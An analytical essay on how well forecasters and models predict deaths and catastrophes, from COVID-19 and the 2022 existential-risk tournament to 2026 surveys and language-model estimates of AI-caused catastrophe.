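On average, 1.8 of an expert's four ranges contained the outcome, while a calibrated expert would expect three to. The average was 0.5 for laypeople and 0.7 for those laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test. If errors followed a bell curve around people's estimates, the experts' ranges for deaths would have needed to be about 2.5 times as wide to contain the outcome 75% of the time, and the laypeople's about nine times as wide. The experts did best on the UK death rate, perhaps because some already knew the early estimates.

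Like many forecasts of a single war, the survey provides less evidence than one might expect from the number of participants. If the winter wave had been smaller, many of the experts' ranges that missed the outcome could have included it. The questions also overlap, because Recchia and colleagues estimated the number of infections by dividing the official death count by a death rate from Imperial College's researchers, and they used the same rate as the answer to the fourth question. If that rate had been 8 per 1,000 instead of 11.8, the answer for infections would have been 9.4 million.

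The survey's design may also have made people look more overconfident than they were. Participants gave a best estimate before giving a range, which tends to make the range narrower, and they had little incentive to be accurate. Neither problem explains why experts did so much better than laypeople, since both groups answered the same questions in the same order.

Combining the experts' ranges gave a better forecast than their median estimate. Recchia and colleagues turned each range into a probability distribution and averaged them. For deaths, the averaged distribution had a continuous ranked probability score of about 24,300 (lower is better). A forecast of exactly 30,000, the experts' median, would have scored 45,346, which is its distance from the actual toll. Averaging helps because it preserves disagreement between experts, including the forecasts of those who expected a much higher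 toll.

Specialists in infectious disease also gave ranges that were too narrow. Recchia and colleagues describe a survey of 18 American modellers on 16 and 17 March 2020. It was one of a series that McAndrew and Reich ran from February to May and reported in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022). The modellers' combined 80% interval for reported US cases by 22 March was 7,061 to 24,180, and 33,404 were reported. For 29 March the interval was 10,500 to 81,500, and 139,061 cases were reported, more than the upper limit given by 15 of the 18 modellers.

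The same modellers did better when forecasting a more distant date, because they allowed for much more uncertainty. Their interval for US deaths by the end of 2020 extended to 1.2 million and contained the toll of 379,705. In early May, experts gave an 80% interval of 118,000 to 1.2 million, and users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gave 120,000 to 460,000. Both intervals contained the toll, but the Metaculus interval gets a better interval score because it was much narrower.

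COVID-19 forecasters mostly underestimated deaths, while Ebola forecasters had mostly overestimated them. Recchia and colleagues cite a review that found only 37% of published forecasts for the 2014 Ebola epidemic were within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Four of the seven "best case" forecasts were higher than the actual toll. Correcting for this pessimism by lowering later forecasts would have made the COVID-19 forecasts less accurate.

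### Model forecasts and the length of the horizon

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub provides a much larger test of death forecasts. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, assessed 28 models over 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021. The models forecast the deaths each state would report in each of the next four weeks. The organisers asked for unconditional forecasts, which should allow for any change in policy or behaviour. In practice most teams still assumed a particular course for policy and behaviour, as the CDC had done for Ebola, but they forecast only four weeks ahead, so the assumption had less time to fail.

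Most models' 95% intervals were too narrow. Coverage ranged from 31% to 93%, and only three models came within five percentage points of 95%. One was the Hub's ensemble, which combined all eligible forecasts. Its 95% intervals contained the reported deaths 90% of the time, and its 50% intervals 53% of the time. It also had the lowest overall error, 39% below that of a baseline that repeated the latest weekly count and added uncertainty based on past changes.

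Forecasts were less accurate further into the future. Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts, measured by the weighted interval score. The two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state had 2.9 to 4 times as much error at 20 weeks as at one week. But for most models, coverage (the share of outcomes that fell within the prediction interval) hardly changed between one and four weeks. Beyond four weeks, up to 20, it was stable or declined.

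At long horizons, the models' intervals widened, but often not enough to keep coverage from falling as errors grew. Cramer and colleagues found that the largest increase in error came from predicting too few deaths, because the models did not allow enough for new waves.

A long forecast may need a much wider range than a short one because small errors in the assumed growth rate compound. If the true weekly growth factor is 20% higher than a forecaster assumes, her forecast will be too low by a factor of about 2 after four weeks and 38 after 20 weeks. Real epidemics rarely grow at a constant rate for that long, which helps explain why the average errors in the Hub increased much less. But a forecaster who expects an epidemic to keep its present course may miss the few periods when such growth occurs.

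The ensemble did worse during some waves than its average coverage suggests. In some, including ones in North Dakota and Florida, its 95% intervals contained the reported deaths less than 80% of the time. Coverage in these waves was usually worse for forecasts four weeks ahead than for those one week ahead. The models generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. The ensemble had the same bias in Louisiana and Michigan, but its intervals there were so wide that they still contained the reported deaths at least 95% of the time.

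COVID-19 deaths may have been easier for models to predict than infections, because people die weeks after they fall ill, so case counts already include many of the people who will die in the next month. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises two studies that compared human forecasters with models on COVID-19, one in Germany and Poland and one in the UK. Groups of human forecasters tended to beat the models on cases, but the models' combined forecast beat them on deaths. The results were the same for self-described experts alone.

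## The 2022 tournament on existential risk and its first resolved questions

Recchia and colleagues could check experts' ranges for COVID-19 deaths after only eight months, but a forecast of the risk of a much larger catastrophe by 2100 will take decades to check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tried to shorten the wait by asking the same people about both the next few years and the distant future. If the people who were most accurate about the near future also agreed with each other about the distant future, there would be some reason to trust their views of it.

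The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people chosen for their high accuracy in earlier tournaments, and the rest were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. One group had 80 members and the other 89, but published accounts disagree about whether the superforecasters or the experts were the larger group.

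### Stages, payments and definitions

Participants first made their forecasts alone, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the results. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated and forecast again. Finally, everyone saw the other groups' forecasts and arguments and could revise their own. The tournament had 59 questions, many with several target dates, which is probably why the institute later counted 172.

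In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people at today's population. The forecasts therefore give only the probability that deaths exceed this threshold, and a war or epidemic that killed 50 million people would not count.

It is difficult to reward forecasters for accuracy on questions that resolve in 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions, which rewards participants for predicting other participants' forecasts. It also offered prizes for persuasive explanations.

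A weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards participants for predicting others' forecasts even when those forecasts are wrong. Someone who believes a risk is 12% but expects the others to say 2% earns the most by predicting 2% for them. People who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source of risk, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. That mistake lowers their reciprocal score even if they are right about AI.

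### What the participants predicted

The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Their forecasts were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes The Economist for most of the 2100 figures below.

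| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |

Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, nearly twice the chance they gave AI. Extrapolating from past wars gives a similar figure. Under Clauset's power law, each large war has about a 0.2% chance of killing 800 million soldiers, and about 22 large wars would begin by 2100 at the historical rate, for a total risk of about 4.5%. The agreement is probably partly luck, since the calculation extrapolates to nearly 50 times the battle deaths of the Second World War, and a nuclear war would kill mostly civilians. There is no comparable historical record for estimating the risk from AI.

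The institute also gave 95% intervals for each group's median forecast of extinction. These are not prediction intervals. They show how much the median might shift with a different sample of participants, so they can be narrow even when individual forecasts differ widely. A reader of the announcement pointed out that the superforecasters' upper limit was only twice the lower one. In the opening stage, individual superforecasters' estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2030 ranged from zero to 21.9%, with a median of 0.0001%.

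Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave different examples. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the survey didn't measure the effect on either group. If the wording changed their answers by even a factor of 10, that would exceed the gap between superforecasters and AI experts on catastrophe by 2100.

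The experts were not a representative sample of their fields either. About 42% had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on existential risk, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Another reader of the announcement cited dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in catastrophe, which would raise their median forecast.

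### Four months of argument

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the original hope for the tournament was that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would together produce a consensus. But Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and payments for persuading people.

According to their 2025 article, this is puzzling if participants weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners would. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their opinions, and do so more freely when their forecasts will not soon be tested. As support, the article notes that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future.

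The same pattern has a more charitable reading. Someone can expect ordinary AI progress over three years and still think that a machine far more capable than people would be extremely dangerous. Her short-range forecasts would look like everyone else's even if she were unbiased. The format of the debate may also have contributed. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled waiting more than a week for replies, reading hastily written notes, and arguing with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One had wanted to set up calls to explore the disagreements.

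### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises how the participants did. The AI results surprised them most. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. MATH contains mathematics competition problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text.

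| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level olympiad performance by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Better language models raised all four scores at once, so the outcomes were not independent. Treated as a single piece of evidence, they are about 2.8 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Treating them as independent would raise that ratio to 65. Someone who had been undecided between the two groups' views of AI progress should now give the experts' view a probability of 74% using the lower ratio, or 98% using the higher one.

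Forecasts over a single year seem to be easier. In a later survey, the median forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly close to the results, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. But the respondents tended to expect rapid progress and a high risk of catastrophe, so their accuracy doesn't show how well sceptics would have done.

Climate technology, by contrast, advanced more slowly than superforecasters and experts had predicted. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had predicted 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much.

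Experts thus expected faster technological change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This may be one reason the groups' overall accuracy was so similar. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was just 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

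Individual participants, however, failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks but made up for it on other questions. The result resembles the early standings in the VIEWS challenge, where a simple record of recent deaths also came out ahead.

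Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation; combining forecasts had also helped with COVID-19. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend line. A median cancels errors in opposite directions but not errors that most people share, such as expecting AI to improve slowly.

### Whether the ranges were wide enough

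On numerical questions, participants forecast five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th, so each gave a 90% interval. The institute's summary compares outcomes with medians and probabilities but does not report how often outcomes fell within these intervals.

The AI results allow a rough check of each group's 90% intervals. This assumes that each probability in the table is the chance of a result at least that good, and that each group's average can be treated as one forecaster's opinion. The experts' intervals would then have contained all four outcomes. The superforecasters' intervals would have contained the three benchmark scores but not the olympiad result, because its 2.3% probability falls within the top 5% that a 90% interval leaves out. That is 75% coverage, but four related outcomes are too few to tell 75% from 90%.

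All four results fell in the top 21% of the superforecasters' probability distributions, which is more worrying. For a calibrated forecaster, this would happen about once in 500 times if the outcomes were independent, but could happen about one time in five if they had a common cause. The forecasts also clearly missed on at least one other question, the price of computing power, which was already outside the participants' combined 90% interval when the institute published its early analyses.

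### Testing whether skill carries over

The tournament's central test compares participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of risk by 2100. Assuming that forecasting skill carried over to long-run risks, the most accurate participants should have given lower estimates if the sceptics were right and higher ones if the worried participants were right.

Neither pattern appeared. The institute reports that correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero and that none was statistically significant. It also divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their median risk estimates. It concludes that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are more credible.

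Given this result, neither group can cite its record on these questions as a reason to believe its own forecast, 2.13% for the superforecasters and 12% for the experts, over the other's. But the result does not show that skill is irrelevant, because the test might have missed a real correlation for several reasons.

One is sampling error. With n participants, an observed correlation has to be larger than about 1.96/√n to be significant at the usual 5% level. For 169 people that is 0.15, and the threshold rises if some of them skipped questions. The accuracy scores are also noisy, since luck decides much of a person's score on 38 questions. Noise of this kind shrinks a correlation according to the formula

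observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences in skill. If that share were 20%, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.13, too small to be significant. The 20% is only an illustration, but the number of truly separate outcomes is certainly lower than 38, because AI benchmarks rise together.

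The participants' skill may also have varied too little for the test to work. Nearly all of them were experienced forecasters or specialists, and the groups' scores were almost the same. Adding members of the public would widen the range of skill but wouldn't help much, because the public's estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of 750,000 between two versions of the question.

Another problem is that the researchers found surprisingly high agreement on 45 short-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI. If a worried forecaster and a sceptic both give an event a 30% chance, they get the same score whatever happens. Such questions are useful for identifying careless forecasters, but not for determining which of two careful ones has the better view of 2100.

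A correlation can also miss a relationship that isn't linear. Suppose the most accurate forecasters all put the risk at about 5%, while half of the least accurate put it at 0.1% and the other half at 20%. The correlation between accuracy and estimated risk could be close to zero, even though accuracy would be a good guide to the most credible estimate. The accurate forecasters would agree more closely with each other, so it would be useful to compare the spread of estimates within each accuracy group as well as the medians.

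### Whether surprise at AI progress should raise the estimate of risk

Even without a correlation, the size of the forecasting errors about AI may be a reason to revise the superforecasters' risk estimates upwards. Their estimates were low partly because they expected very capable AI to be far away. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. The survey defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world to a comparable degree. When asked to assume that AGI would arrive by then, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%.

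These numbers allow a rough estimate of how large the revision should be. The overall risk is

P(extinction) = P(AGI) × P(extinction | AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(extinction | no AGI)

The superforecasters' figures imply a risk of about 0.11% if AGI does not arrive by 2070. Raising the chance of AGI by then from 13% to 50% would increase the overall risk to about 0.55%, and raising it to 100% would increase the risk to 1%. A superforecaster who accepted that she had badly underestimated AI might therefore reasonably more than double her estimate, but it would still be well below the AI experts' 3%. The calculation combines medians from different questions, which may not be exactly consistent with one another.

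The remaining disagreement is about what capable AI would do and how people would respond. A gold medal in mathematics is evidence that a system can solve hard problems, but not that it would try to harm anyone, that its operators would fail to stop it, or that it could kill people living in remote places. Sceptics can therefore accept every benchmark result and still think the risk would be low if AGI existed. Military modellers in 1991 similarly forecast the performance of aircraft well but not the behaviour of soldiers.

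This reply is logically sound but too generous to the sceptics in one respect. Their estimate of 1% assumed that AGI would arrive before 2070. If it arrives much sooner, governments and companies will have less time to prepare, so the risk given AGI may also be higher. Someone who was surprised by the speed of progress should therefore reconsider both the probability of AGI and the risk given AGI. How much to change the estimate of that risk is a matter of judgement, because none of the 38 outcomes measured it.

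A smaller project by the Forecasting Research Institute looked for more direct evidence on this. It brought together 22 people, far fewer than most of the institute's later panels. One group put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. They searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. Choosing questions this way makes better use of short-run forecasts than scoring people on whatever happens to resolve early.

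### The questions that resolve in 2030

The next large set of answers from the tournament is due in 2030. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Experts therefore rated a yes nine times as likely as superforecasters did, while superforecasters rated a no only 1.09 times as likely as experts did. The question separates the groups better than most, but its answer depends on Bostrom's opinion.

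Other AI questions cover the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, American spending on computer research and development, the share of software and information services in the US economy, and labour force participation in rich countries. These last measures may be better evidence than benchmarks of whether AI is changing the world outside the laboratory. On climate, the organisers will be able to score forecasts about global temperature, the share of electricity from solar and wind, hydrogen, and carbon capture.

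In the 2030 questions about deaths, both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by then, and participants also estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would cause significant casualties. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030, the superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance and the experts 0.35%. If none occurs, that would barely distinguish the two forecasts, because the outcome is only 1.003 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate as under the experts'.

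## Current estimates of AI-enabled catastrophe

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published estimates of the chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe that ranged from less than 1% to 70%. Most of these researchers were answering different questions, since some counted only the deaths of hundreds of millions of people as a catastrophe and others counted a $100 billion loss. Each of the main estimates gives the probability that harm will pass a threshold by some date, rather than a range of deaths like those that forecasters published before the Gulf War or the invasion of Iraq.

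### Surveys of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In May and June 2026 the institute asked the panel about an AI-caused catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the overall medians, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the medians for slow and rapid AI progress.

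| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The institute describes the risk as roughly five times as high in the rapid scenario, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelve times as high. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because governments have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill 10% of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

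The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller event, that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. A single airliner crash caused by AI would meet that threshold. The median expert gave it 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

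For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, but each expert rated only the ones they knew about, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163.

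For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable social damage, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Assuming no new precautions, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming that governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, the average was still more than 10% for five risks and more than 5% for all 24.

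Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for a combined probability of these risks, and in the study's press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), they advise against calculating one because the categories overlap. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But if the same events caused all of them, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest estimate for any single risk.

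*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert gave 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also adopted safeguards and screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA became mandatory.

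The researchers then gave the virology test to existing models and found that they had already reached that level, which the median participant had not expected until after 2030. The 1.5% figure is therefore probably closer than 0.3% to the experts' view of present conditions, although the virology test was only one of the assumed abilities. The 1.5% also includes epidemics in which AI plays no part, so AI's contribution is the difference between the two figures, 1.2 percentage points. If the risk stayed at 1.5% a year, the five-year risk would be 7.3%.

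By far the highest estimate for an extreme outcome came from people who work on preventing it. In February 2026, leaders in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a small summit, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, not just AI, and included futures in which people survive but lose control of what happens to them. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

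### Language models as forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which collects forecasts from AI models instead of people. It uses the four models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, with at most one per model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. AIRO publishes the median of their forecasts.

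On 10 September, the median probability that AI would cause the deaths of at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Given the median, the other two must have been between 4.5% and 7.5%, which makes Opus 5 the outlier.

AIRO's estimate for 2050 soon changed to less than 5%, according to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), a column first published on 23 September. AIRO's estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was still 8.5%. The median comes from only four models, so a new forecast from one of them can move it that far.

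The institute trusts the models mainly because one of them matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That result is weaker support for AIRO's conditional forecasts, such as the estimate that the risk by 2030 would be 1.42 times as high if AI progressed faster than the models predicted. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

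The models' forecasts are also less independent than they look. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Kauk asked 241 language models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question in an earlier survey, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

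Kauk doubts that the models reached the same conclusion independently. In 18% of cases, their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so they were probably repeating an average of what people had written. They may also agree because developers train them on similar text with similar methods. Agreement among AIRO's four models is therefore weak evidence that their forecast is right.

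### Deaths and dollars

Several of these estimates count money as well as lives, and they differ widely in how much money they treat as equivalent to one death. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Stephen Casper, gives another definition. He and his co-authors define a major AI-enabled terrorist event by thresholds from laws on advanced AI.

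| Estimate or definition | Deaths | Damage that also counts | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's smaller event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Casper's terrorist event | 50, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |
| One of AIRO's severity levels | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| Catastrophic harm in the Delphi study | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

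An AI-caused disaster would probably meet LEAP's threshold by killing 50 people long before it did $100 billion in damage. In the Delphi study, the threshold of $100 billion in losses is much easier to reach than the threshold of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

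Ordinary crime could reach even the $100 billion threshold. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, or about $105 billion over five years at the same rate. Only some of those losses involve AI, but the figure covers only reported losses in one country. An expert who added up several years of AI-assisted fraud could therefore expect "catastrophic" harm without expecting anyone to die. Of the five risks that stayed above 10% even with precautions, one was environmental harm and another was inequality and unemployment. Both seem more likely to reach the threshold through financial or social damage than through a million deaths in five years. The study is therefore not evidence that experts see a 10% chance of a million deaths from each of 18 risks.

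### A spread of opinions is not a prediction interval

In 2024, forecasters from the group Samotsvety estimated the chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. Six of them gave forecasts of 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group published an overall estimate of 10% and gave the range as 1% to 40%.

The range of 1% to 40% measures only how much six people disagreed, so it is not a prediction interval. A prediction interval for deaths can be checked against the actual toll. This event will either happen or not, so no outcome can fall between 1% and 40%, and nobody can calculate the range's coverage or interval score. If all six had said 10%, the spread would have been zero, but they would still have been unsure whether AI would kill nobody or many millions.

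Two other kinds of interval can also be mistaken for forecasts of how many people will die. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for their figure of 21.5%. Like the intervals from the 2022 tournament, it reflects only the sample of experts. Kauk asked each model for a 90% interval around its own probability, which shows the model's uncertainty about its answer.

When forecasters disagree, the published figure depends on how researchers summarise their answers. Samotsvety's six forecasts have a mean of 17.3% and a median of 13%. The group used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 9.7%. In the survey of 1,321 AI researchers that Kauk cites, the median was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The Delphi study reports means and LEAP reports medians, so the Delphi figures would probably be higher even if the two panels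 held identical views.

One of the Samotsvety forecasters who explained their reasoning saw a 40% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years. Counting wars fought with AI, that forecaster put the chance of AI killing a million people in one year at 70% if superintelligence arrived and 20% if it did not. The overall chance is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%. Someone who left out such wars, or expected superintelligence much later, could accept most of this reasoning and still give a far lower figure.

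### Reading a range of deaths from several thresholds

Forecasters can derive a range from probabilities at several thresholds, but not from just one. An exceedance curve shows the probability that harm will reach or pass each of several levels. The high end of a 90% interval is the level that harm has a 5% chance of passing. The low end is the level it has a 95% chance of passing, or zero if the chance of any serious harm is below 95%.

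AIRO's levels range from about 1,000 deaths, through 100,000, to 10% of humanity (about 800 million). In the following example for 2030, the last probability is AIRO's and the other two are invented.

| Harm caused by AI by 2030 | Chance of at least this much |
|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths or the equivalent | 10% |
| 100,000 deaths or the equivalent | 2% |
| 800 million deaths | 0.47% |

The 5% point lies between the first two rows. If the curve is a straight line between neighbouring levels when both deaths and probabilities are in logarithms, the toll x with an exceedance probability of p is given by

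log x = log x₁ + (log x₂ − log x₁) × (log p₁ − log p) / (log p₁ − log p₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two levels, and p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities. With p = 5%, x is about 7,300, so the 90% interval runs from zero to 7,300 deaths. The toll with a 1% chance of being passed is about 7.4 million, a thousand times higher.

As with large wars, the 90% interval leaves out most of the expected deaths, since the 0.47% chance of 800 million deaths alone adds 3.8 million to the expected toll. The interval also mixes deaths with damage, which counts towards the lower levels. At AIRO's exchange rate, $16 billion in losses would equal 7,300 deaths. A real curve would also have to count the same kinds of harm at every level, whereas AIRO's lower levels cover the accumulated harm from incidents such as cyberattacks and epidemics, and its highest covers a single catastrophe.

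For 2050, AIRO's own probabilities are enough to locate the high end of a 90% interval roughly. At launch, AIRO's probability of at least 800 million deaths was 6%, more than the 5% that such an interval leaves above its high end, so the high end was above 800 million. By the time of Harford's column, the probability was below 5%, so the high end was below 800 million. Because the curve is so flat, a small change in one probability can move the end of the range a long way.

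LEAP's two forecasts for 2050 are a 62% chance of at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a 2% chance of at least 800 million deaths. A straight line between them gives an 8% chance of at least a million deaths and a 90% interval from zero to about 10 million. This range is rough because the 62% includes events that cause only financial damage, and the line assumes a steady decline between two widely separated levels. The experts may instead think that an AI able to kill a million people could probably kill a billion, in which case the curve would fall steeply at first and then level off.

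On this line, each tenfold increase in deaths lowers the probability by 38%, compared with 70% in the power law that Clauset fitted to past wars. The experts' answers therefore imply a much heavier tail for AI disasters than the historical record shows for wars.

The Delphi study gives enough information to limit part of a curve showing the chance of reaching each severity level. For dangerous capabilities, the average severity was 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. If that is the average of the levels weighted by the experts' points, it equals 1 plus the chances of reaching at least levels 2, 3, 4 and 5. The chance of level 5 is 21.5%, so the other three add up to 227.5%. None of them can exceed 100%, so the chance of reaching at least level 4, "severe", is at least 27.5%. It is at most 76%, because reaching a higher level is never more likely than reaching a lower one. Severe harm starts at $100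 million in losses, so even this part of the curve is a poor guide to deaths.

### What remains when the questions match

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears when the estimates use the same thresholds and dates. LEAP's experts gave the smaller event a 62% chance and the larger one a 2% chance by the same year, a 31-fold difference within the same group. Their estimate for the larger event was 17 times as high for 2100 as for 2030. For a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, AIRO's launch figures were only 1.6 times as high as LEAP's for 2030, 3 times for 2050 and 2.5 times for 2100.

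LEAP and AIRO also have figures for a catastrophe from any cause, and subtracting the AI figure gives a rough estimate of the risk from everything else:

| | AI | Any cause | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, by 2050 | 2% | 4.2% | 2.2 points |
| AIRO, by 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 2.5 points |
| LEAP experts, by 2100 | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| AIRO, by 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 6.7 points |

The experts and the language models nearly agree about nuclear war, natural pandemics and other non-AI dangers up to 2050, so most of the gap between them concerns AI. Different expectations about the speed of AI progress may explain part of this gap but cannot explain all of it. AIRO's 6% and 12.3% are close to the 5% and 10% that LEAP's experts gave assuming rapid progress, but its 0.47% for 2030 is less than half of their figure on the same assumption.

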